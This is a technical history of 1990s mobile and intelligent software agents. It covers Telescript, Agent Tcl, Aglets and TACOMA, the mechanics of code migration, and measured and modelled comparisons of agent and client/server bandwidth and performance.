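# Software agents that roam networks, learn and correlate data: the 1990s idea and where it led

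## What a software agent was, and where the idea came from

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user with some freedom to decide how and when. In the 1990s, as the Internet opened to the public, universities and companies tried to build agents that would use it to find information for their owners, learn what the owners liked and buy things for them. In the boldest designs, the agents would leave the owner's computer and travel from machine to machine until the job was done.

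New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994) opens with an errand typical of the time. A holiday is less than a week away, and nobody has booked a flight or a room. A helper program goes out and searches the travel agencies' computers. It already has a record of its owner's tastes (walking rather than sunbathing, a particular seat on each type of aeroplane), and it sends video of a choice of hotels to the office computer or home television. Nicholas Negroponte, then director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared such a helper to an English butler.

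The errand requires four abilities. The program has to move to the agencies' computers, read records that every agency organises differently, and learn its owner's tastes. It also has to act, because finishing the job means making a booking, which, unlike a search, commits somebody's money.

An agent could have some of these abilities without the others. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes a similar errand. White wrote it for General Magic, the Californian company behind an early commercial system called Telescript. A traveller named Chris enters his dates, airline and card number on a hand-held communicator. Software on the device creates an agent, which travels to the airline's computer and passes the details to a program there. That program checks the name on the card against the agent's owner and books the seat. Before returning with the confirmation number, the agent creates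 a second agent, which stays dormant at the airline until the day of the flight, then checks the flight every hour and returns to Chris with news of any delay. These agents move and act, but they don't read anything written for people or learn, because the airline's program uses a language agreed on beforehand and Chris types in his own preferences.

### Clients, servers and programs that travel

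White proposed an alternative to the ordinary way of using a network. A server is a shared computer that does work for many users on request. The client is the user's own computer, or the program on it that makes the request. They normally work together by remote procedure call, in which the client sends a request, and the server runs one of its own procedures and sends back the result. White's example is a user who wants to delete old files from a server. The client makes one call to get the names and ages of the files, picks out those that are too old, and then makes a separate call to delete each one. Every call takes a request and a reply, so deleting ten files takes 22 messages.

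A mobile agent is a program that can stop running on one computer, travel over the network with its data and continue on another. The program itself determines when and where it moves. The computer that receives and runs it is its host. In White's example, the agent goes to the file server, checks the files' ages and deletes the old ones there, so only the agent has to cross the network.

A learning agent uses examples or feedback to learn about its user or the sources it consults, and it can do this without moving between computers. *Agents of Cooperation* (Peterson, 1999) describes an email agent that Pattie Maes and her coworkers at MIT designed in the early 1990s, which learned from its user's reading habits how to sort messages by priority.

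### The Internet these programs were meant for

The World Wide Web was tiny at the start of this period but grew very fast. *Web Growth Summary* counts 130 websites in June 1993, 10,022 in December 1994 and 100,000 in January 1996. In the second half of 1993, the number was doubling in under three months. The Internet itself grew more slowly, and *Internet Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) counts 1.3 million computers on it in 1993 and 9.5 million in January 1996. Most people were still not online. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found 14% of the public going online in June 1995 and 22% in September 1996.

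Those who did go online mostly had slow connections. Georgia Tech's GVU Center surveyed Web users in April 1995 and reported in *Speed of Connection to Internet* that 44% connected at 14 kilobits per second, the most common speed, and 13% at 10 megabits per second. A one-megabyte file takes nearly ten minutes to arrive at the slower speed and less than a second at the faster one. A home computer also had to share the household's one telephone line with voice calls, as White pointed out, so it connected only now and then. That made a travelling program attractive, because the computer could dial in, send the agent off, hang up, and collect the results in a later call.

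The other difficulty was finding things. Gray (1996), in *Credits and Background*, describes the Wanderer, which he wrote in the spring of 1993 to discover new sites, as the first automated Web agent or "spider". Despite its name, the Wanderer stayed on its own computer. It was a crawler, a program that fetches web pages by following links. By January 1995 Lycos, a search service at Carnegie Mellon University, had catalogued 270,000 documents, about 5 percent of what was on the Net, according to a BusinessWeek report in Elon University's archive of predictions.

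A bigger catalogue would not have solved the problem. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, gave examples of things that were hard to find by keyword, such as a reliable florist in Chicago, the weather forecast for Boston and the fax number of the White House. Search services did not index the databases that held much of the useful information. The rest was mostly on pages written for people, where a program could match words but could not tell which number was the fax number.

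### Two lines of ancestry

One source of the idea was artificial intelligence (AI). *Software Agents* (Nwana, 1996) traces this line to the actor model, which Carl Hewitt proposed in 1977. An actor is a self-contained piece of software with its own internal state and address. It runs at the same time as other actors and interacts with them only by exchanging messages. Researchers in distributed AI, a field that developed in the late 1970s and the 1980s, then divided hard problems among several reasoning programs, which had to share out the work and settle conflicts by negotiation.

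New Scientist counted Archon among the first software agents. In 1987 a Spanish electricity company wanted to link the many different makes of computer that controlled its grid. Archon gave each computer an agent that watched the local database. If a power station in one sector was running low, the agent there could ask agents in other sectors whether they could divert power. An agent could refuse, and Chris Winter of BT's laboratories thought this was one of the main differences between agents and ordinary programs, which have to obey commands. Archon's agents sent information to each other but did not move between computers.

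The other line came from systems research, the branch of computing that builds operating systems and networks. In the 1980s several experimental operating systems could move a running program to another machine, usually to relieve an overloaded processor. This technique was called process migration. In *Mobile agent applications*, a collection of interviews with people in the field, Milojicic (1999) recalls that the problem was hard and attracted many doctoral students, and that industry adopted none of the interesting research they produced. Towards the end of the decade, researchers at MIT developed a more modest technique called remote evaluation, in which the client sent the server a procedure to run. Because the procedure had not yet started, there was no partly finished work to transfer with it.

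Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø, one of Milojicic's interviewees, learned from process migration that a system should not force a program to move in the middle of what it is doing. Moving is much simpler when the program is ready for it, so the program should decide when and where to go. By the late 1980s, Siemens's "Intelligent Moving Processes" already worked as mobile agents, though they were not called that. As Nwana describes them, a program ran until it came to a "move" statement, and the system then packed it up with its data and shipped it to another machine, where it carried on.

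*The Digital Library Project* (Kahn and Cerf, 1988) combined the two lines in a plan for a national system of digital libraries, in which programs called Knowbots would do the work. Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf had earlier designed the Internet's basic protocols. A Knowbot could stay on one machine or move between machines, and the system could clone or delete it. If a user could describe a document only vaguely, one Knowbot would take the request in ordinary English and others would plan the search. If the document was probably not in the user's own library, a temporary retrieval Knowbot would go out over the Internet to look for it. A courier Knowbot would accompany each document to report its use and protect the owner's rights, and a "cartography" Knowbot would learn where to find material on a given topic.

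Kahn and Cerf described all four abilities but not a way to build them. They wrote that the details of construction were "not fully determined" and that even checking a user's request was largely a matter for research. Their description of Knowbots sorting and mining the economic records of daily life comes from a passage set in an imaginary 2003. Three years later, *KNOWBOTS(TM) Deliver The Goods* (Calcari, 1991) reported a much narrower project, a tool for searching the Medline databases of the US National Library of Medicine.

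### What counted as an agent

By the mid-1990s the word "agent" was widely used. Nwana, who worked at BT Laboratories, thought there was no chance of an agreed definition. Travel agents and estate agents had used the word long before researchers did, and within computing it covered very different kinds of work. It also had commercial value. The market research firm Ovum predicted that sales of agent software and products in the United States and Europe would grow from $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion in 2000. Lenny Foner of MIT had complained in 1993 that most products sold as agents were hardly more autonomous than a regularly scheduled batch job.

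Nwana's test required a program to have at least two of three attributes: autonomy (working without human guidance), cooperation with other agents, and learning. An autonomous program that cooperated was a collaborative agent, like those of distributed AI, and one that learned was an interface agent, like Maes's mail sorter. Most expert systems failed the test because they worked on their own but neither cooperated nor learned. A program with all three attributes would be a "smart" agent, but Nwana said none existed.

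Nwana's final classification had seven types: collaborative, interface, mobile, information, reactive, hybrid and smart agents. One reviewer of the article fairly objected that this list mixed up what agents do with the technology inside them. One program can easily be both an information agent and a mobile agent, since the first term describes its job and the second how it gets around. Nwana rejected much of the criticism but admitted to sacrificing accuracy for clarity. The mobile type fits especially badly, because Nwana held that mobility was neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. The popular press, however, treated "agent" and "mobile agent" as nearly the same thing.

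In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected about ten rival definitions and found that some covered almost anything. A leading AI textbook, for instance, defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If input counts as perceiving and output as acting, every program qualifies. Under their stricter definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be started again. A spell checker that the user has to open fails too, though one that corrects text as the user types might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accepted in order to have a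 definition.

Much of the disagreement over what counts as an agent comes from two everyday senses of the word, which Franklin and Graesser distinguish: one who acts, and one who acts in place of someone else with permission. They built their definition on the first sense, so it includes thermostats and bacteria. Nwana, like Etzioni and Weld, had the second in mind, in which the program always acts for a user. The second sense is more useful for programs on the Internet, where an agent may spend its owner's money or use its owner's password. In either sense, an agent doesn't have to learn or move between computers.

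### Two communities and one word

Researchers on intelligent agents seldom worked with researchers on mobile agents. David Kotz of Dartmouth College, who helped lead a mobile-agent project called Agent Tcl, told Milojicic in 1999 that the association between the two groups was "almost an accident", the result of both using the term "agent". Intelligent-agent researchers came from AI, while many mobile-agent researchers, including Kotz, came from computer systems, and the groups had different goals and ways of looking at a problem. Kotz admitted that his group did not know well how to make a program autonomous, and said the other group generally gave little thought to mobility.

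Johansen's account of his own project supports this. He and his colleagues started work on Tacoma, a system for moving code between computers, in August 1993, prompted by the sudden growth of the Internet. They began calling their programs agents about half a year later, after hearing of General Magic. Tacoma would move more or less any code, whether or not it was intelligent.

In AI research, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington built the Internet Softbot (short for "software robot"), an agent that took a goal from its user, then planned and ran the commands needed to achieve it. The Softbot did not move between machines, although New Scientist presented it in 1994 as one of the first mobile agents. Etzioni and Weld wrote in 1995 that they saw no reason why it should move, because its commands could already reach distant machines and moving might expose the user's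 goals and preferences to others. They also called the belief that General Magic had intelligent agents roaming the Internet "fiction", since intelligent agents were still under development and few sites ran the software needed to receive a travelling one.

At the end of the decade, the US military research agency DARPA was paying 20 to 25 groups from both communities to build a shared system. By then enthusiasm had cooled. In 1996 Nwana had warned that an organisation that ignored agents might be committing commercial suicide. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) recounts that three years later Nwana and a colleague conceded that expectations had been too high. The idea came back in 2001 with the Semantic Web, a proposal to publish data in a form that programs could interpret, and again with today's agents, which use a large language model to make decisions.

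| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Kahn and Cerf publish their plan for Knowbots. |
| 1990 | David Gifford and James Stamos publish their case for remote evaluation. |
| 1993 | The Wanderer begins regular traversals of the Web in June; work on Tacoma starts in August. |
| 1994 | Lycos begins cataloguing the Web in June. |
| 1995 | AT&T, Sony and the Japanese telephone company NTT announce a Telescript service for Japan in July; France Telecom announces a Telescript licence in October. |
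| 1996 | Nwana and Franklin and Graesser publish their classifications. |
| 1997 | An industry body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, issues its first specifications, including a common language for messages between agents. |
| 1999 | Milojicic writes that the promised deployment of mobile agents "has not materialized". |
| 2001 | Tim Berners-Lee and colleagues set out the Semantic Web, with agents at its centre. |

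## How a running program moves from one computer to another

Computers had been sending programs over networks for some 20 years when mobile agents appeared. An office computer, for example, would load a program from a file server and then run it. A mobile agent moves after it has started running, so the receiving computer has to continue a half-finished job. White explained that an ordinary program in a language such as C cannot move this way, because neither its instructions nor its working data will carry over to a different make of computer.

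General Magic designed a new language, Telescript, and an interpreter for it, called the engine, which read an agent's program and carried out its instructions. All engines packed, unpacked and ran agents in the same way, so an agent could stop on a hand-held communicator and continue on a mainframe. Developers had to use Telescript only for the agents and the parts of a service that agents dealt with. They could leave the screens and databases in C.

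### Places, meetings and connections

Telescript treats a network as a collection of places, each offering some service to the agents that enter it. One computer can hold many places. In White's example, a mainframe acts as a small shopping centre, with a ticket place, a flower place and a directory place that lists the others. Each place normally has a stationary agent that provides its service.

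A visiting agent sent to get theatre tickets uses the "meet" instruction to approach the ticket agent. If the ticket agent accepts, each can call the other's procedures without using the network. Agents in different places use "connect" instead, which opens a channel between them. The visiting agent might send a seating plan over this channel to a second agent on the user's device, which shows the plan to the user and sends back the chosen seats.

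Every agent and place has an authority, the person or organisation it represents. An agent can check the authority of any place or agent it deals with and cannot hide or falsify its own. Places on computers run by the same authority form a region, and an agent's authority must be proved when it enters a new region.

### One trip, step by step

An agent leaves by executing the "go" instruction with a ticket. According to General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), the ticket can give the destination's name, its address or just the class of place to visit. It can also set the means of travel and the longest time the trip may take, and request a permit (a set of limits) for the agent to hold on arrival.

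The engine then turns the agent into a string of bytes containing its code, its data and a record of the point it has reached. The sending and receiving engines authenticate each other, for example by public-key cryptography, in which a computer uses a secret key to prove its identity and others check the proof with a matching public key. The bytes cross the network, and the receiving engine rebuilds the agent from them. If several places fit the ticket, the engine tries each in turn until one admits the agent. The agent resumes there at its next instruction. It also receives a ticket stub, which describes a way back.

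A trip can fail because no suitable place admits the agent or because time runs out. The "go" instruction then produces an error, which the agent's own code has to handle. The agent may still be where it started, or it may be in a third place, possibly in a different region. General Magic warned that a trip could, in rare cases, leave two copies of the same agent. Each agent has a marker that shows whether it might be a duplicate. An agent sent to buy a flight should check this marker before paying, because the other copy might also buy a seat.

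An agent can be in several places at once by using "send", which creates copies of it and dispatches each with its own ticket. When several copies go to the same engine, only one set of bytes crosses the network.

### Deleting files and waiting for a price

In White's file-deletion example, deleting n files by remote procedure call takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 202 for 100 files. Sending an agent takes one message regardless of the number of files, or two if the agent has to come back and report.

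The comparison depends on what the server already offers. If the server had a ready-made procedure for deleting everything over two months old, the user would need only one request and one reply, and an agent would save almost nothing. White argued more broadly that the server's makers cannot foresee every such procedure, and that an agent lets users supply the missing ones. *D'Agents* (Gray, Cybenko and colleagues, 2001) describes this problem in a system built for soldiers and intelligence analysts. The system's news database could search by keyword and return whole articles, but an analyst might want only articles of a certain length. A visiting agent could select those on the server. Message counts also don't reflect message size, and an agent can easily be larger than the data it keeps from being sent.

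In White's other example, a shopping agent waits at a warehouse place for a price to fall. White printed the code for both the agent and the warehouse. The warehouse cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of every month, without telling customers in advance. The agent arrives with the name of a product and the most its owner will pay. It asks the warehouse to signal any price cut, checks the price once on arrival and then does nothing until a signal comes.

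Suppose the agent arrives on 10 January, the product costs $100 and the limit is $90. The price falls to $95 on 1 February and to $90.25 on 1 March, which is 25 cents too high. On 1 April the third cut brings it to $85.74, and the agent returns home. Its owner's device did not have to be connected during the nearly twelve weeks it waited.

The agent uses at most 90% of the time and computation in its permit and reserves the rest for the return trip. It returns to report the price to its owner once the price is low enough, or to report an error if it reaches the 90% limit first. It doesn't buy the product, so the owner still has to place the order.

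### Strong and weak mobility

The shopping agent can continue from its next instruction because Telescript has strong mobility, which moves a program with its exact point of execution. Weak mobility moves the code and data, and the program restarts at a fixed entry point. The difference is mainly the call stack, the computer's record of which procedures a program is in the middle of and what values they are using. According to *Understanding Code Mobility* (Fuggetta, Picco and Vigna, 1998), the system restores the program's position under strong mobility, but under weak mobility the programmer has to reconstruct it from the data that moved with the code.

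Robert Gray (not the Gray who wrote the Wanderer) demonstrated Dartmouth College's system in *Agent Tcl* (1996) with a small agent that visits a list of machines and finds out who is logged on to each. With strong mobility, the program is a simple loop that jumps to the next machine and checks who is logged on. With weak mobility, it starts afresh on every machine, so it has to carry a record of its place in the list. Here the record is a single number, but Gray pointed out that an agent with a more complex task has to record more. Gray and colleagues later reported that, in their experience with undergraduate programmers, strong mobility seemed easier to understand and use.

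Systems that could move a program partway through its run were harder to build. Agent Tcl ran programs in Tcl, an existing scripting language whose interpreter could not save a half-finished script. When the standard interpreter came to a loop, it called itself to run the commands inside, so part of the script's position was stored in the interpreter's own call stack. Gray changed the interpreter to keep a separate list of unfinished commands, which it could pack up and send. Scripts then ran about 20% slower, though Gray expected to recover much of the loss. The Dartmouth group later renamed the system D'Agents and modified a Java interpreter in a similar way.

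Companies mostly avoided such changes. A research group can ask its users to install a special interpreter, but Gray and colleagues noted that this would have made a commercial product harder to sell. Nearly all commercial systems, including IBM's Aglets, had only weak mobility. Aglets ran on standard Java, and Lange writes in *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* that he and his co-author modelled it on the applet, a small Java program that a web browser downloads and runs. An aglet starts at the same procedure on every host it visits, though its programmer can add procedures that run just before it leaves or just after it arrives.

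TACOMA, the system from Tromsø and Cornell, had no separate instruction for moving an agent. *An Introduction to the TACOMA Distributed System* (Johansen, van Renesse and Schneider, 1995) describes an agent that puts its source code in one folder, its data in another and the name of its destination in a third, and bundles the folders into a "briefcase". The agent then calls "meet", which can deliver the briefcase to an agent on another machine. The receiving agent might be a Tcl interpreter, which takes out the code and runs it.

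A running TACOMA agent can send its code and latest data to another machine, but what starts there is a new program, which has to work out from the data what the original had already done. Researchers disagreed about whether this counts as migration. The TACOMA project's *Project Overview* states that an agent may migrate to other hosts during execution, while Fuggetta and colleagues held that TACOMA agents cannot move once they have started.

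| | Telescript | Agent Tcl / D'Agents | Aglets | TACOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Telescript | Tcl, later also Java and Scheme | Java | Tcl in version 1.0, later C and others |
| Mobility | Strong | Strong for Tcl and Java | Weak | Weak |
| Where the agent resumes | The instruction after "go" | The statement after "agent_jump" | A fixed procedure | The start of the code in the briefcase |
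| Who packs the data | The system | The system | Java's standard routine for packing objects | The programmer |
| How the code travels | With the agent | With the agent | With the agent, or fetched from a server | With the agent |

### Files, threads and missing code

Even strong mobility does not transfer everything a program uses. A program that has opened a file on one computer holds a reference that is not valid on the next. The process migration systems of the 1980s handled such references so that a program could continue as if it had not moved. Agent Tcl did not handle open files, so a programmer had to make the agent read whatever it needed before it moved. TACOMA explicitly separated the data an agent carried in the briefcase from the data it left on the host in a "file cabinet".

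Telescript agents needed files less, because the language kept all their data in permanent storage and did not let them operate the host computer directly. They could still lose a connection when they moved. An agent could hold a token for an existing link between two engines and reserve that link for later trips, but the token no longer referred to anything once the agent moved to another engine.

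Threads cause a similar difficulty. A thread is one sequence of instructions in progress, and a program can run several at once. If one thread executes "go", the others may not be ready to move. D'Agents moved only the thread that executed the command. Gray and colleagues suspected that most systems did the same, but found that the literature seldom made this clear. They classed Telescript agents and aglets as single-threaded. However, General Magic's Telescript manual describes agents with several threads, because an engine could start a new thread to handle a meeting request while the agent's main work continued. NOMADS, which had its own Java interpreter, could move every thread. The problem does not arise in TACOMA, which starts a new program on the second machine.

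A host also needs the agent's code. The sender can push all of it along with the agent, or the host can fetch each piece when the agent first needs it. Fetching starts the agent sooner, avoids sending code that the host will never use and lets hosts keep copies of common pieces. But the agent still depends on some other computer after it has moved. Gray and colleagues rejected fetching from earlier hosts for this reason. They had designed D'Agents for laptops and wireless links, where the machine an agent came from might be switched off or out of range when the agent needed more code.

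Pushing the code is difficult in Java because a program consists of many separate units, called classes, and it's hard to tell in advance which ones an agent will use. Most Java systems sent the classes they could find by inspecting the agent's objects, but this missed some. Mitsubishi's Concordia sent much of the code along with the web address of a home server that held the rest. Aglets could also push code or fetch it from a server.

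### How an agent chose its route

"Go" takes an agent to a destination, but the agent needs a way to find one. White's shopping agent specifies only a place of the class "warehouse". He admitted this would not be enough in a marketplace of even moderate size, where the agent would first have to visit a directory. In another of his examples, an agent looking for a camera gets a list of shops from the directory place, narrows the list to shops in the owner's area and visits each one, keeping details of the three cheapest.

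In Telescript, an address could include advice about which regions an agent should pass through on the way. But General Magic conceded that the network might have "only an imperfect ability to route agents" between distant places.

Dartmouth's agents could change their plans as they travelled. Rus, Gray and Kotz (1997), in *Transportable Information Agents*, gave them three network "sensors". The first checked whether the agent's current host was connected, by sending a short test message to every machine on the local network and waiting for any reply. The second sent a test message to a particular site to see if it was up. The third estimated the speed of the link to a site from a table of past traffic that weighted periods differently. If an agent planned to visit sites A, B, C and D in that order, but A was down and B was up, it would switch to B, A, C, D. It would do the same if A was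 up but had a much slower link than B.

Agents got their list of sites from what the group called virtual yellow pages. "Navigation agents" scattered around the network listed services that registered with them under keywords, and a "specialist agent" on each machine stored the locations of some of these navigation agents. *Autonomous and Adaptive Agents that Gather Information* (Rus, Gray and Kotz, 1996) follows one customer agent through the system. Its local specialist directs it to two navigation agents on two other machines. It travels to the first, which has no record of the service it wants, then to the second, which does, and finally to the service itself. The first two trips served only to find an address, and a stationary program could have made the same queries by sending messages.

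Customers could also return to the navigation agents and report how fast and useful a service had been. The navigation agents averaged these reports and normally recommended the service with the best average. Because this rule alone would never have led customers to try a new service, the agents gave each newcomer an inflated score until customers had visited it a set number of times. They also occasionally recommended a service at random, in case a bad one had improved. In simulations, Rus and colleagues found that the method always eventually settled on the best service, though it could need many trials. The simulated customers reported honestly on services of known quality, but on an open network a seller could have sent agents to praise its own service.

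The group also tested the navigation on real machines. Several computers of different makes held collections of computer science reports, each with its own search program. An agent looked up the collections in the yellow pages, visited each one once, ran its owner's query and returned with the results. In an extended version of the test, the researchers launched the agent from a laptop named Bond, then unplugged the laptop, carried it to another laboratory and reconnected it under a new network address. When the agent finished its search and tried to jump back, Bond was no longer there, so the agent waited on a "dock", a permanently connected computer assigned to the laptop. Once Bond was back online, it contacted the dock, which sent the agent on. This was a single demonstration on the researchers' own network, but it showed that an agent could return to a computer that had moved while the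 agent was away.

### What happened when a host crashed

Dartmouth's search agent could cope with some failures. If its next site had crashed or did not exist, the jump produced an error and the agent went on to another site. If the search program on its current host stopped responding, the agent waited for a while and then left. But if the host crashed, the agent was lost. Gray's 1996 design for Agent Tcl included saving agents to disk so that a server could restore them after a failure, but he had not yet built this part. Five years later, Gray and colleagues wrote that D'Agents, like most mobile-agent systems, still lost agents when their host crashed.

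Telescript handled crashes much better. Its engine continuously saved the state of every agent to permanent storage, so when a crashed engine recovered, its agents recovered too. According to General Magic, a crash only made them unavailable for a time. White's shopping agent would have needed this protection, since it might spend months on somebody else's computer. But the saved copy was on that same computer, so the agent could recover only if the computer did.

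Other systems left more to the programmer. An aglet could save a copy of itself at any time, but in a crash it lost any work done since the last copy. TACOMA's hosts wrote each arriving briefcase to disk, and when a host restarted, it launched any agents in a special system cabinet. An agent could survive a crash by saving itself there, although Gray and colleagues thought this took quite a bit of work from the programmer. Concordia, by contrast, saved every agent automatically before and after each jump.

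Planned shutdowns were easier to handle. According to Lange, one advantage of mobile agents was that a host about to shut down could warn the agents on it and give them time to move elsewhere.

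## When sending the program beats fetching the data

A mobile agent saves network traffic when it is smaller than the data it keeps off the network. But the host must then do work that the user's machine would otherwise do.

Helin, Laamanen and Raatikainen, in *Mobile Agent Communication in Wireless Networks*, show when moving a program saves traffic in a single exchange. If the program stays at home, a request and a full reply cross the network. If it moves, its code, data and current state cross instead, followed by the filtered reply. Moving saves traffic when the whole agent is smaller than the request plus the part of the reply that it discards. For example, a 10-kilobyte agent facing a 40-kilobyte reply has to discard about a quarter of it to break even. Size also matters on an unreliable wireless link, because a large agent may not get across before the link fails, while the same program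 exchanging short messages from home might have finished.

### Scouts for the USS Coronado

*Performance Analysis of Mobile Agents for Filtering Data Streams on Wireless Networks* (Kotz, Cybenko and colleagues, 2002) describes how the US Navy tried this kind of filtering in Fleet Battle Experiment Echo, held around San Francisco Bay in March 1999 with more than 15 ships and 12,000 sailors and Marines. Aboard the command ship, the USS Coronado, a Lockheed Martin program called CAST looked for signs that an enemy was about to launch a ballistic missile.

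About every four minutes, CAST created a "scout" agent of roughly 1 kilobyte. The scout crossed a satellite link of 768 kilobits per second to a simulated intelligence feed on shore, where it checked reports as they came in and sent back only those relevant to its event. The reports were about 150 bytes each and came in bursts of five to ten, about four minutes apart. CAST used the results to alert the air commander, who sent out surveillance and launched a simulated strike.

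During the exercise, the satellite link often failed for a few seconds to an hour at a time. Scouts already on shore kept working and held their reports until the link came back, while new scouts kept trying to cross. A filter installed on shore beforehand would also have kept working, but the Navy would have had to know in advance what to look for. Kotz and colleagues pointed out that each missile event involved a different location, set of reports and timeline.

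Nobody measured how much bandwidth the scouts saved, because the schedule left no time to run an ordinary client/server version for comparison. Kotz and colleagues built a mathematical model instead.

### The bandwidth condition

In the model, a server receives a stream of data and reaches its users over a shared wireless channel. The server can broadcast the whole stream and leave each user's computer to filter it, or each user can send agents to the server, one for each task, that send back only what is relevant. One broadcast serves every user, but each agent sends its own copy of what it finds, so the advantage of agents shrinks as their number grows.

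Let d be the rate at which data arrives, in bits per second. An agent examines a fraction F′ of the stream and forwards a fraction F of what it examines, so F′F is the share of the whole stream that it forwards, averaged over all the agents. Together, m agents send m·d·F′F bits per second. If r new agents arrive each second and each is K bits long, their trips add rK. Because of protocol overhead, neither method can use the channel's full capacity. Call the usable bandwidth Ba for agents and Bb for broadcasts. Agents take up less of the channel when

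(m·d·F′F + rK) / Ba < d / Bb

Multiplying by Ba, dividing by d and solving for m gives

m < (1/F′F) × (Ba/Bb − rK/d)

Kotz and colleagues measured the overheads on a 2-megabit wireless network in their laboratory. Broadcasts reached 84.0% of the channel's nominal speed and agents' messages reached 70.8%, so Ba/Bb is 0.843.

The share of relevant reports matters most. In the exercise, about one report in three was relevant. Kotz and colleagues expected about one in 200 in a real operation, because the sensors would pick up far more unrelated activity. They also assumed five sensors, each sending 100 reports a second, and up to ten new scouts a second.

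| Symbol | Meaning | Exercise | Expected real operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F′F | Average share of the stream that one agent forwards | 1/3 | 1/201, or about 0.005 |
| Ba/Bb | Usable bandwidth for agents divided by that for broadcasts | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| r | New agents per second | 1/240 | 10 |
| K | Size of an agent, in bits | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| d | Incoming data, in bits per second | 25 to 50 | 600,000 |
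| m | Number of agents for which agents use less bandwidth | Below 0.5 at best | Up to about 141 |

By the formula, a hundred agents in the real operation would use about 539 kbps of the link, compared with 714 kbps for broadcasting everything.

For the exercise, the limit is less than one agent, so even a single scout would have used more bandwidth than sending everything. In four minutes, 750 to 1,500 bytes of reports arrived on shore. A scout's trip took 1,024 bytes, and sending the relevant third of the reports took another 250 to 500 bytes. Kotz and colleagues wrote that the agents lowered bandwidth use in the exercise too, but their figures support this only if the link was full duplex, so that traffic in one direction took no capacity from the other. In that case the limit rises to two agents. Either way, the amounts were tiny for a 768 kbps link, so the large saving comes from the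 model's assumptions about a real operation.

Those assumptions are also hard to reconcile with the scouts' job, which was to stay and watch. If ten arrive every second, each must leave after about 14 seconds to keep their number below 141. If they stayed for four minutes, there would be 2,400 of them, and each would have to forward a far smaller share of the stream for the agents to save anything. Kotz and colleagues thought that in many applications agents would stay for a long time and new ones would rarely arrive. With r at zero, the limit is about 168 agents.

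The result also depends on the scouts being small. If each were 10 kilobytes, launching ten a second would require 819 kbps, more than the link's total capacity. Kotz and colleagues concluded that hosts should keep copies of agents' code to avoid sending it over the link repeatedly.

### What the host pays

The server's processor might have set a lower limit than the link. Kotz and colleagues had no measurements of how much computing CAST's scouts used, so as a stand-in they timed an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in images. On a 450 MHz server, the detector took 111 milliseconds to process about as much data as one agent would examine in ten seconds. Starting and ending an agent took another 40 milliseconds.

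At ten launches a second, starting and ending agents would use 40% of the processor's time. The remaining time would be enough for 54 agents, far fewer than the 141 that the bandwidth condition allows. Filtering short reports may need less computing than finding edges, and a larger server could run more agents. But with broadcasting, the server does almost no work, and each user's computer does its own filtering. The test laptop was slower than the server and could still have run about 42 such filters.

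### Tests with up to 20 users

*Mobile-Agent versus Client/Server Performance* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 2001) reports the direct comparison that the Navy exercise had lacked. The researchers tested three agent systems (D'Agents, NOMADS and Lockheed Martin's EMAA) on a search of 60 documents, each 4 kilobytes, for three keywords. In the client/server version, each client fetched all 60 documents and searched them. In the agent version, an agent went to the server, searched the documents there and brought back only the matches, which the researchers fixed at either 5% or 20% of the total. One to ten clients shared the network, each making a query about every two seconds.

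The client/server program was written in C++, which took about 3 milliseconds to search the documents. The agents were written in Java, which took 56 to 62 milliseconds in D'Agents and 89 to 96 in EMAA. D'Agents and EMAA were still clearly faster overall than client/server at 1 and 10 megabits per second (Mbps), but client/server was faster at 100 Mbps. NOMADS was far slower than client/server at every bandwidth because its developers had not yet tuned their Java interpreter. In a later version of the study, Gray and colleagues added a fourth system, corrected the EMAA data and again found that the agent systems behaved similarly but differed in absolute speed.

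Gray and colleagues extended the test to 20 clients using only D'Agents. On a 10 Mbps network, nine clients fetching all the documents nearly filled the link. Ten would have needed 10.5 Mbps, so queries began to take more than two seconds and the clients had to slow down. With agents, queries stayed under two seconds with up to 20 clients. At 1 Mbps the agents eventually filled the link too, but query times still grew much more slowly than with client/server.

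The agent's code was only 3.2 kilobytes, but its variables, point of execution and packaging brought the total to 16.5 kilobytes. The agent crossed the network twice, and on the way back it also carried 4.5 kilobytes for each matching document. If 20% of the 60 documents matched, the round trip moved about 87 kilobytes, while fetching all 60 moved about 252. By this count, the agent would have sent less data if it brought back no more than 48 documents. A smaller search, with 20% still matching, would have needed at least ten candidate documents to make sending the agent worthwhile.

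These figures also help explain why the result reversed between 10 and 100 Mbps. The agent saved about 165 kilobytes of traffic, which takes 132 milliseconds to send at 10 Mbps but only 13 at 100 Mbps. Searching in Java instead of C++ took D'Agents about 59 milliseconds longer. For a single user, the time saved would equal the time added at around 22 Mbps, or somewhat less if packing and restarting the agent are included. When many users share the link, each gets only part of its capacity, so agents can remain worthwhile on a faster network.

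Writing agents in a slower language favors fetching the data. In earlier experiments by the Dartmouth group, agents written in Tcl took so long to pick out the relevant documents that fetching everything was faster even at 10 Mbps.

The choice of language in the tests was fair to client/server, but Gray and colleagues assumed that the server had no ready-made operation for the job, as in White's file-deletion example. They also turned off encryption and agent identity checks, which would have added overhead to each trip on an open network.

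### One trip was usually enough

All of these agents made a single trip to the data, and the Dartmouth agents then returned directly to their home machines. Dag Johansen's group in Tromsø at first treated agents that visited several machines as the normal design, but Johansen told Milojicic that single-hop agents dominated once the group built real applications.

One of these applications searched an archive holding terabytes of raw satellite images. The group sent TACOMA agents of 5 to 6 kilobytes to filter the images where they were stored. It also built a client/server version for comparison, and Johansen reported that the agents saved a "tremendous" amount of bandwidth. In another application, a user sent an agent from a mobile phone to a weather server. The agent stayed there and phoned the user when a chosen weather condition occurred.

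Johansen counted any code that moved with its data as a mobile agent, no matter how few machines it visited. But an agent that makes only one trip needs few of the mechanisms that support roaming. Remote evaluation, the older technique of sending a server a procedure to run, would also provide much of the saving.

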